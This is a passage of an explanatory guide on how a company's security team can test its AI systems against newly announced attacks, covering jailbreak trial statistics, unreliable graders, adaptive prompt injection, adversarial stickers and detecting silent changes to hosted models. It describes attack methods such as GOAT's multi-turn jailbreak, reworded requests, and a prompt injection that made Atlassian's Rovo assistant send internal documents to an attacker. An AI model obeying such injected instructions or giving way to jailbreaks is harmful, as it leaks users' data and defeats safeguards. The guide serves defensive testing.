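A new attack can also take time to reach the tools, because someone has to write a probe for it and then release a new version. Garak now has a probe for GOAT, an attack from October 2024 in which one language model plans a conversation to gradually overcome another's defenses. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, dates one garak release to February 2026, and Rubinlake lists others in May, August and September. A team could therefore wait up to three months for the next release, though it can install garak's development version sooner. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* lists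 PyRIT releases in July and September, and the July release included techniques ported from garak.

Ostrey's team should therefore expect to add the attack by hand in the week of an announcement. This is easy if the attack is a fixed list of prompts, but an attack like GOAT takes more work because it needs a second model as the attacker and usually a third to judge the replies. garak's documentation recommends using different models for these roles, because a model that attacks and judges itself may miss successes.

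### How many tries are enough?

Suppose every try has the same chance p of success, and the result of one try has no effect on the others. The chance that n tries all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team has seen n failures and no success, it can work out the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with that result. By convention this is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, known as the 95% upper bound:

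p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tries, the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer, 1%, and is easier to remember.

If each try succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who also makes 300 tries has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. So a team could see 300 failures in a row on an assistant that an attacker would very likely break with the same number of tries.

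Turning the formula round gives the number of tries the team needs to rule out a given success rate:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Success rate to rule out | Tries needed, all failures | Attacker's chance of success in 300 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

It often makes more sense to start from the attacker. If the team expects someone to make K tries and will accept a chance q that one of them succeeds, it needs

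n = K × ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q)

If an attacker makes 300 tries and has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, n is about 17,500, or 58 tries by the team for each of the attacker's. Ostrey can probably run that many on its own servers for one attack, but nobody could read all the replies.

Common practice falls far short of these numbers. By default, garak makes five attempts per prompt, and if all five fail, the success rate could still be as high as 45%. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which used garak to compare models, sampled each probe three times. If all three attempts fail for a single prompt, the success rate could still be as high as 63%.

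If some tries succeed, the team can estimate a range for the attack's success rate. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion. One success in 300 tries gives a range of roughly 0.06% to 1.9%.

All these figures assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. If the team has set the model to always choose its most likely next word, it will give nearly the same reply every time, so 300 tries of one prompt provide little more information than one. The test should therefore use the same sampling settings as the live assistant.

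Harmful requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a jailbreak always works for one of 100 requests and never for the others, so its average success rate is 1%. If an attacker picks one request at random and repeats it 300 times, the simple formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The real chance is 1%, because repeating a request that fails never helps. If the attacker instead tries each of the 100 requests once, success is certain, but the formula gives only 63%.

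Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They assume that the success rates of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. From a test with n tries per request, they predict the share of requests that an attacker would break within N tries:

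share broken in N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken in n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α comes from the number of successes each request had in the test. A small α means many requests almost never succeed, so extra tries help the attacker less. Suppose Ostrey tries 100 requests 100 times each, breaks 30 of them at least once, and estimates α at 0.4. The formula predicts that 1,000 tries each would break about 72 of the 100 requests.

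When the researchers used 100 tries to predict an attack's success rate over 1,000, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth, so a team that tries each attack only once could worry about the wrong one.

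### How a test can miss an attack that works

One genuine success on a faithful copy shows that the assistant is exposed, whatever happened in the other 299 tries. Someone should read the reply and confirm that the copy had the same settings as the live system, but after that little doubt remains. A run with no successes is much weaker evidence that the assistant is not exposed, even if the team has done the arithmetic correctly.

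Part of the reason is chance, because a model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, their graders (programs, often language models, that decide whether an attack has succeeded) counted none of the replies as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times, a language model that graded by written criteria found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and a grader that checks 100 replies has 100 chances to make a mistake.

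Graders are a larger problem than many teams probably expect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have little training data. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases across three models. With a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the replies were, the figure was 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

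Graders can also miss successes. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) kept the prompts, replies and scoring instructions the same and changed only the grader. On one set of 900 replies, small graders with eight or nine billion weights reported a success rate of 1.0%, against 24.8% for the comparison. If the higher figure is right, such a grader catches about one success in 25. A team that used it and saw no success in 300 tries could rule out only true success rates above about 25%, rather than above 1%.

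*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human judgements on two sets of replies. The most accurate, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless replies. JADES splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It did better than graders that ask a model for one overall verdict, but one of the two sets came from the paper that introduced JADES.

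*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks and found that they did little better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, but as little as 45% of the time on one model's replies in this study. Agreement was probably lower here because the study included only replies that another grader had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and left the doubtful cases.

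Ostrey's team would be in the same position after a first automatic pass. If the jailbreak never works and the grader wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless replies, 300 tries will produce about 17 false alarms. A second grader may not help much in sorting them, so a person should read all 17. The team should also read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed, to estimate how many successful attacks it missed.

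A grader can give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis and colleagues found that measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten agreeing verdicts instead of one. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader. Their tests were small, with as few as ten prompts, and a consistent grader can still be wrong. Requiring ten agreeing verdicts on one reply is a sensible way to remove false alarms. Requiring the jailbreak itself to work ten times in a row would not suit Ostrey, since an attacker needs it to work only once.

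The wording of a jailbreak also affects whether it works. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a second model rewrote each harmful request in five persuasive ways, and the researchers counted the best result. According to a grader that scored how specific and convincing the replies were, the rewritten requests succeeded in 22% of cases on Llama 2 7B, 36% on Qwen3 8B and 100% on Vicuna 7B, compared with 0%, 0% and 24% for the original requests. Some of that difference comes from having five attempts instead of one. The size of the effect also depends on the grader, as a classifier trained on human preferences put the success rates for the rewritten requests at only 0%, 2% and 18%. Even so, a team that tests only the published text of a jailbreak will know little about how its system responds to a lightly edited version.

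The most serious gap in testing with a fixed list of prompts is that real attackers change their approach when they see what the system refuses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that several defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, so the 50% doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use, but it does show that the fixed test was misleading.

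*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found the same pattern. One filter stopped every fixed attack on every model tested, but the generated attacks regained some success against most defences of this kind. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a team using it could not have told a good filter from a useless one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

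In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

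The formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% for those 15,000 failures, but it doesn't apply here because each attack built on the ones before. *Cortex* recommends counting a whole sequence of adaptive attempts as a single trial. Code can find a known secret in a reply much more easily than it can recognise every kind of harmful advice, so Ostrey could expect this defence to protect customers' data better than it prevents jailbreaks.

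A reasonable plan for testing the assistant is to run the published jailbreak and some rewordings of it several hundred times each, then give one or two people with full knowledge of its filter a few days to beat the system. If they fail, the team can record how long they tried and what they knew, but it can't honestly convert that into a percentage.

### Testing the image classifier

If the announcement describes an adversarial example instead, the team can run a stronger test on its image classifier. Ostrey has the weights, so an engineer can calculate how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. Few attackers could do this, because most see only the classifier's decisions. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026) simulates their position with more than 20 named attacks on classifiers, including image classifiers, that the tester can only query.

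A classifier that resists attacks calculated from its weights will probably resist weaker ones too, though an attack can also fail because the team ran it badly. If the attack works only with the weights, the team has found a weakness, but the system is exposed only if an attacker could get the weights or achieve the same result without them.

How the photos reach the classifier matters just as much. If customers upload them, an attacker controls every pixel. Ostrey's website may shrink and compress the pictures, which can destroy a delicate pattern, so the team should send the altered files through the upload page on a test copy of the system. If warehouse staff take the photos, the attacker has to change the object itself, perhaps with a printed sticker. The team would then print the pattern, stick it on some returned tools and photograph them with the warehouse cameras at different angles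 and in different light. It should not count 300 photos of one sticker on one spade as 300 independent tries.

The classifier also makes mistakes without any attack, so the team should photograph each item with and without the sticker and count only the items whose classification changes from right to wrong when the sticker is added.

If every attack fails, the team has learned only about the attacks it tried. A certified robustness result is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's answer to a particular input, so it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

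One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a photo with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. A small change to the original photo shifts all the noisy copies slightly, and mathematicians can calculate how far such a shift could move the vote. For a classifier with two answers, like Ostrey's, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

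where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

Spread evenly over a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size alters each value by less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a size of about 17, or 27 times the limit. The certificate would therefore protect Ostrey against faint noise in an uploaded file, but not against a sticker or the trigger of a typical backdoor.

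The guarantee also applies to one photo at a time, and only to the smoothed classifier, which is slower because it processes many copies of each photo. Noise usually lowers accuracy as well. Defences without a certificate can also lower accuracy. Lohn and Hoffman mention a competition winner whose accuracy dropped from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half of the time.

A certificate would help even less with the support assistant. Someone can rewrite every word of a request without changing its meaning, and no simple measure of distance counts such a change as small. Researchers can certify a language model against narrow kinds of change, such as a limited number of added words, but not against every rewording.

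### Replaying old attacks after every update

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. If Ostrey fine-tunes the assistant again, edits its instructions or installs a new version of vLLM, a jailbreak that used to fail may start to work. A security team can rerun old attacks after every change, as software developers do with a regression suite, a collection of tests for old bugs. PyRIT's command for single, automated runs suits this purpose because the program that installs each update can call it.

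For every attack, the suite should keep the exact prompts, the number of tries, the sampling settings, the grader's instructions and all the replies. When the team eventually replaces the grader, it can regrade the old replies with the new one to see whether a change in the success rate comes from the assistant or from the grader. *The Missing Compliance Class* suggests reporting how many replies fell into each category and how much the grader's verdicts vary, and both are worth keeping too.

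Small differences between runs can be due to chance. Suppose a jailbreak had no successes in 300 tries before an update and six in 300 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, the chance that all six would fall in the later run is about 1.5%. That would be convincing for one attack, but in a suite of several hundred attacks, a few differences of this size could easily appear by chance. The team should read the six replies first. If they are genuine successes, the assistant is exposed now, whether or not the update caused it. Running the attack on the old version again will show whether it did.

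Tests that reuse old attacks also become easier to pass, even if the system is no safer. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, many developers use specific examples of attacks to build their defences. If Ostrey adds its saved jailbreaks to the assistant's training data, the assistant may learn to refuse those prompts but remain open to similar ones. The team can keep some prompts out of training and write new versions for each run. *AutoDojo* similarly requires every generated attack to differ from the originals.

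The test suite can also break, for example if an update to the testing tool changes how it formats messages. Ostrey can guard against this by including the unmodified Fennel-7B in every run. Its weights never change, so if the jailbreak stops working on it, the team should repair the test before trusting any result that shows the assistant resisting the jailbreak.

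## What can be checked when another company runs the model?

Ostrey can test a jailbreak on a private copy of its support assistant, but it has no copy of the model behind its writing tool. The tool is a small program that adds Ostrey's instructions to whatever an employee types and sends both to a supplier's model through an API, an interface that lets programs query the model. If researchers announce an attack on that model, the team can work only with what it can observe from outside the model.

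| Part of the system | What Ostrey can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name in its settings, perhaps with a date | Weights and training data |
| Serving software | Whatever the supplier publishes | Programs, versions and settings |
| Filters and hidden instructions | Their effects on replies | Their contents |
| Changes | The supplier's notices | Any change the supplier doesn't announce, and when it happened |
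| Ostrey's own program | Its prompts, its users, and what the replies can set off | Nothing is hidden |

The team can learn a good deal from the last row. Suppose the announcement concerns prompt injection, which could reach the model in an email that an employee pastes in. The tool only returns text for the employee to read, and it can't send messages or open customer records. An attacker could probably do little more than insert a false claim or a bad link into a product description. The team can work this out without asking the supplier, but it would have to ask about a flaw in the supplier's servers that leaks one customer's queries to another.

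### The same name, a different model

Suppliers often offer two kinds of model name. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, while a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, points to one version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common problems in programs that use language models, lists relying on an alias alone as a fault, because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind it can change without notice. Ostrey's tool could then behave differently even though nobody at Ostrey had changed it.

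In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model developers with public APIs tell their users. All nine used model names with versions or dates, but only five documented a way to pin an exact version, and only two published a list showing which version each alias pointed to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. If researchers report that an attack works on "deepseek-chat", a reader needs to know the date of their test to work out which release they attacked.

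Eight of the nine developers kept a public list of changes. Most of these lists covered new models and prices well, but only two flagged changes that affected safety.

Even when a model has a dated name, the supplier can keep the weights and change the filter, the hidden instructions or the rules that route requests to different models. The same model can also behave differently at two companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter, so a jailbreak's success rate on one doesn't reliably predict its success rate on the other.

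Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders confirm that the model answering their queries was the one described in its safety report. But they found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so this kind of checking is technically possible. One person scored the companies and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure what companies publish, so a low score doesn't show that a company made secret changes.

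Providers also retire dated versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. When Ostrey has to move to a new version, its old test results no longer apply.

### Detecting a change from the replies

Ostrey may be able to detect a change even if the supplier doesn't announce it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use statistical tests to check whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. One set comes from the service and the other from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.

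1. The tester sends the same prompts to both and collects several replies to each.
2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same character. This is their similarity.
3. The tester then calculates a distance between sets A and B:

   distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

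4. To see whether the distance could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates it. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantised models and models with watermarked output (text with a hidden statistical pattern). Power was much lower for the mildest quantisation, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The test nearly always detected that a different model had replaced the original, except when one Llama model replaced another, when power could be about 75%.

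The researchers then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one company. The endpoints offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

Ostrey has no reference copy of its supplier's model, so it would have to compare the model's current replies with replies it saved earlier. That could reveal a change since then, but not whether the supplier was running the advertised model at the time.

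Cheaper tests use a single word of output. Some services return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the token it chose. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the letter "x" every hour and compared the average log probabilities from one day to the next. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It only works on services that return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so.

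Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

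*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does not need the model's token probabilities. The tester finds prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, even with the model's randomness at its minimum setting. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The tester saves 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later requests three more replies to each for comparison.

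If the ties are exact and the model hasn't changed, the three new replies to one prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time. The chance of this on all five prompts is about 0.1%. The researchers also counted a change on a live service only if it lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model.

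The next table compares these tests with a fourth, described below, which is for services that replace only some replies. An AUC score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores come from somewhat different sets of altered models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Test | What the tester needs | Queries and cost | Detection in controlled tests | Findings on real services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
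| Comparing whole replies | A reference copy or saved replies | About 250 replies, under $1 | Median power of 77.4% | 11 of 31 endpoints differed |
| Tracking log probabilities | A service that returns them | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.915 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints |
| Tracking tied tokens | Prompts that produce a tie, found on about three-quarters of endpoints | 15 replies per check, $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.9 | 8 changes on 53 endpoints |
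| Counting surprising replies | The weights of the advertised model | 200 replies, under $0.16 | Power of 33% to 100% in the main tests, with one reply in ten replaced | At most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest endpoints |

If Ostrey detected a change, it would have reason to repeat any attack it had already tried on the writing tool, but it wouldn't know what had changed or whether the tool was now safer. Detecting no change is weaker evidence. If the supplier removed a filter that blocks only harmful requests, the reply to "x" would stay the same while the tool became easier to attack. The team would also need to replay a few old attacks, and should ask the supplier first. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

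### Is it the model the supplier named?

A dishonest supplier could send some requests to a cheaper model and charge for the better one. This could expose the customer to attacks as well as overcharge them. Suppose one request in ten, chosen at random, goes to an older model with a known weakness. An attacker who sends 22 messages has about a 90% chance of reaching the older model at least once, but a customer who tests a jailbreak two or three times will probably not reach it.

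*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of whether a service's replies all come from the model it advertises. The tester runs that model locally and measures how unlikely it would be to write each reply. Honest companies use different settings, which shift all these measurements together, so the test first adjusts for that. It then counts the replies that still look very unlikely. If there are more than honest settings would produce, the tester concludes that some came from another model.

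With 200 requests and one reply in ten coming from a substitute model, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. It had no power against one combination, an earlier release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. The researchers also adapted two older tests for short replies, including one by Gao and colleagues, and neither detected any substitution at this rate.

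*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest supplier could recognise unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model, so test prompts should look like ordinary traffic. The paper's test and *API-TAIL* both need a copy of the advertised model, so neither would help Ostrey if its supplier keeps the weights private.

If a model can use tools, a tester can check which tools it chooses instead of how it words its answers. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that puts the model in set situations and compares its tool choices with those of a trusted reference. The test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tried. Tool choices change less than wording does when a company edits the model's instructions. The test would suit an agent better than Ostrey's writing tool, which has no tools to call.

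Resellers are a more obvious risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They compared 24 endpoints from three of these services with known model fingerprints. Eleven failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time, and the resold versions were right about 37% of the time.

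A fingerprint gives only a probable identification, and the researchers don't claim to know what the sellers intended. They chose three popular services, so the failure rate may not hold for others. But if a company buys through such a reseller, the official developer's notices may describe a model the company isn't using.

### What suppliers tell their customers

Since tests can't show what the supplier has changed, Ostrey depends on notices for the rest. Suppliers differ in when they publish one.

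OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, dated 20 November 2025, covers important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes. The company will "generally not" reserve a number for flaws on its own servers, and the policy excludes jailbreaks, which people should report through separate channels. If Ostrey's supplier had the same policy, a scanner would normally find no record of a jailbreak or a repaired server flaw.

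Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud providers had traditionally not disclosed flaws that customers didn't need to fix, and announces that Microsoft will start issuing CVE numbers for critical ones. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026), a result of this change, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, that could disclose information. The record is tagged "Exclusively Hosted Service". Customers have no installed copy whose version they could check against the record, so it serves only as a notice.

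Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. Its scope includes services as well as software, so it can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its hosted products, though it isn't committed to doing so in every case. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers reports of technical flaws in its own internet-facing systems and excludes systems that other companies control. A customer who uses an Anthropic model through another company's cloud may therefore have to watch for notices from both companies.

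An analyst can learn from one sentence of a good notice whether a system is exposed. In 2026 GitLab, which makes software for developers, disclosed a critical flaw in its AI Gateway, which connects its products to AI models. A logged-in user with access to GitLab's agent platform could escape a restricted environment for prompt templates and run commands on the server. SC Media's *GitLab warns of critical AI Gateway vulnerability allowing command execution* reports that companies running the gateway themselves had to install version 19.2.4, 19.3.2 or 19.4.1, and that customers of GitLab's hosted gateway were already protected. Each customer only had to know whether it ran the gateway itself. A supplier could publish the same information as a VEX statement.

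Customers have more to work out when someone other than the vendor announces an attack. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a prompt injection against Rovo, an AI assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. Hidden instructions made the assistant send internal tickets and documents to an attacker without anyone clicking on anything. The attack bypassed the organisation's setting for controlling web searches, so a customer that had restricted them could wrongly conclude it was safe. To judge its exposure, a customer would have to find out whether Rovo was on, which documents it could read, and whether outsiders could add text to any of them. It would also need Atlassian to confirm whether the attack still worked.

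Even a clear notice may not show whether a customer was attacked before the fix. In May 2026 Microsoft published three critical Copilot flaws that could disclose information, all of which it had already fixed on its servers. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* reports that customers of the cloud service didn't need to do anything, which means they had nothing to install but doesn't rule out earlier attacks. Security Point Break (2026) notes that such fixes leave customers to check their own logs and settings, and gives the example of a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Power Pages that attackers exploited before Microsoft repaired it. Ostrey can check its logs of what employees sent to the model, but it can't read the logs on the supplier's servers.

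### What European law requires

Two EU laws require some suppliers to disclose more. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for products with digital elements. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and require makers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Makers must also inform affected users. An attack that exists only in a research paper doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline.

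The Act covers hardware and software that companies sell, along with any remote processing that the maker designed and the product needs to work. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a web browser. If Ostrey's supplier sold a desktop program that depended on a hosted model, the model's servers would probably count as part of the product if the model was the supplier's own, but probably not if it belonged to a third company. Ostrey's tool queries a hosted model directly, so the team shouldn't rely on getting a notice under this law.

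Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. Ostrey could ask for this documentation because it wrote its own tool. If it had bought a finished tool, the documentation would have gone to the tool's maker. The documentation should describe what the model can and can't do, which inputs it accepts and, in general terms, its training data. The Act doesn't require a list of known attacks or their success rates.

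Abraham and Bucknall identify a second gap, which is that the rules don't clearly define terms such as "substantial" change. The European Commission's guidance includes a threshold based on computing power, but this mainly suits further training and leaves out many changes to filters, hidden instructions and routing. The researchers propose requiring suppliers to log any change to such parts within a fixed period and to repeat their safety tests if a model's abilities or refusals change enough. They also propose legal protection for people who test services in good faith. The thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations, and the researchers expect suppliers to resist them. The log of changes would help Ostrey most, because it would show the team when to repeat its own tests.

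### One fix for everyone, but fewer ways to check

Hosting arguably makes exposure easier to handle. Microsoft (2026) reports that it updates its cloud services continuously, often without customers having to do anything. Ostrey had to check four conditions to decide whether its support assistant was exposed to the vLLM flaw. If the writing tool's supplier used vLLM, one team could do that work for every customer. GitLab's hosted customers were safe while others still had to update.

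The argument is strongest for flaws in serving software, which have a definite fix. It is weaker for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because the supplier can usually make an attack succeed less often but can't prevent it entirely. An update may even make one attack work better while making attacks less successful overall. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research on a similar effect called "negative flips", in which a new version of a model is better on average but worse at a specific task.

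Central control also means one mistake can reach every customer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. They also cite three incidents that year in which altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. These incidents, though not outside attacks, show that a supplier's monitoring can miss a change that affects many customers.

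A team can keep one fixed version of an open-weight model and repeat a test on it at any time. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes this argument for research. Ostrey could move the writing tool to such a model on its own servers and test every attack properly, but its own staff would then have to find and repair every flaw in the serving software. That probably isn't worth the work for a tool that only drafts product descriptions. The decision would be closer if the hosted model could read customer records or issue refunds.

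## When is it better to act before the answer is known?

Ostrey's team would need several days to test the jailbreak properly on a copy of its support assistant, and the supplier of its writing tool might take longer to answer a question. Attackers can try the jailbreak in the meantime. The team can reduce the risk by acting before it knows whether a system is exposed, but it may then have to accept the drawbacks of protection it didn't need.

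### How soon do attacks begin?

Published figures for the time from disclosure to the first attack range from days to months. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells intelligence on exploits, covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time from the publication of the CVE record to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For about 23% of the flaws, that evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, and for another 15% it came within the next 31 days.

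*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives a median time to exploitation of 3 to 11 days, depending on severity, for flaws from 2024 to 2026 in the EU's vulnerability database, compared with about 550 days for 2019 to 2021. Part of the fall comes from the method. The database snapshot dates from 1 July 2026, so a flaw published that spring could count only if attackers had used it within weeks. VulnCheck's list includes 55 flaws that were more than four years old, which lengthens its median. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out that organisations rarely publish when an attack first happened, so the dates are also uncertain.

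Some figures track exploit code rather than attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public exploit code as the supply of attack technology and real attacks as its use. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the median gap between a CVE record and the first related exploit on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. But VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with its figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

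So far, AI has probably done more to increase the number of known flaws than the number of attacks on them. In June CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and attacks on unpatched systems. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum reported that AI had made exploits faster to write. But VulnCheck found attacks on only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, about the same rate as for all flaws. That rate reflects which flaws attackers choose, so it doesn't show how much AI helps them exploit those flaws.

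Attackers already target AI software. VulnCheck lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including Ollama and LiteLLM. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, collected login credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

None of these figures covers jailbreaks, which rarely have CVE records. A published jailbreak prompt is already a working exploit, so an attacker can try it within minutes. Even ordinary software takes defenders a median of 43 days to patch, up from 32, according to Tenable's (2026) summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report.

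### Fix first or find out first?

Speakers at the CVE Program's forum disagreed about how defenders should spend their limited time. Chris Nims of the US bank Capital One argued that engineers can take longer to work out whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. Nims described using AI to write the fixes, about 80% of which needed no changes, though a person still reviewed each one. Frequent releases then put the fixes into use quickly.

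If investigating a flaw takes more work than fixing it, the team should fix it even if it suspects the flaw is harmless, because the most an investigation can save is the work of an unnecessary fix. The fix also protects the team against its own mistakes and against later changes to the system.

Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence and Ray Carney of Tenable argued that an organisation should rank flaws by whether attackers are using them and by the organisation's own exposure. Hansen said that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use, and that no organisation can give them all equal attention. Carney added that a CVE record shows that a flaw exists, but not whether to fix it first. VulnCheck's figures support this, since the exploited flaws it added in the first half of 2026 equalled only 1.4% of the CVE records published in that period. A team that fixes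 flaws in the order they arrive will spend most of its time on ones that nobody attacks, while attackers may be using one further down the queue.

Ranking by known attacks also has a weakness, because the lists lag behind the attacks. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy servers, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys noted at the forum that a minor flaw can become serious when combined with others.

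The better approach depends mostly on how much downtime and staff time a fix takes. Nims's approach suits a company that can test and release updates automatically. If each update means an evening of downtime and staff have time for only a few, Hansen and Carney's ranking will prevent more attacks. Ostrey has one vLLM server, so it should probably just update it.

### Why this is harder with models

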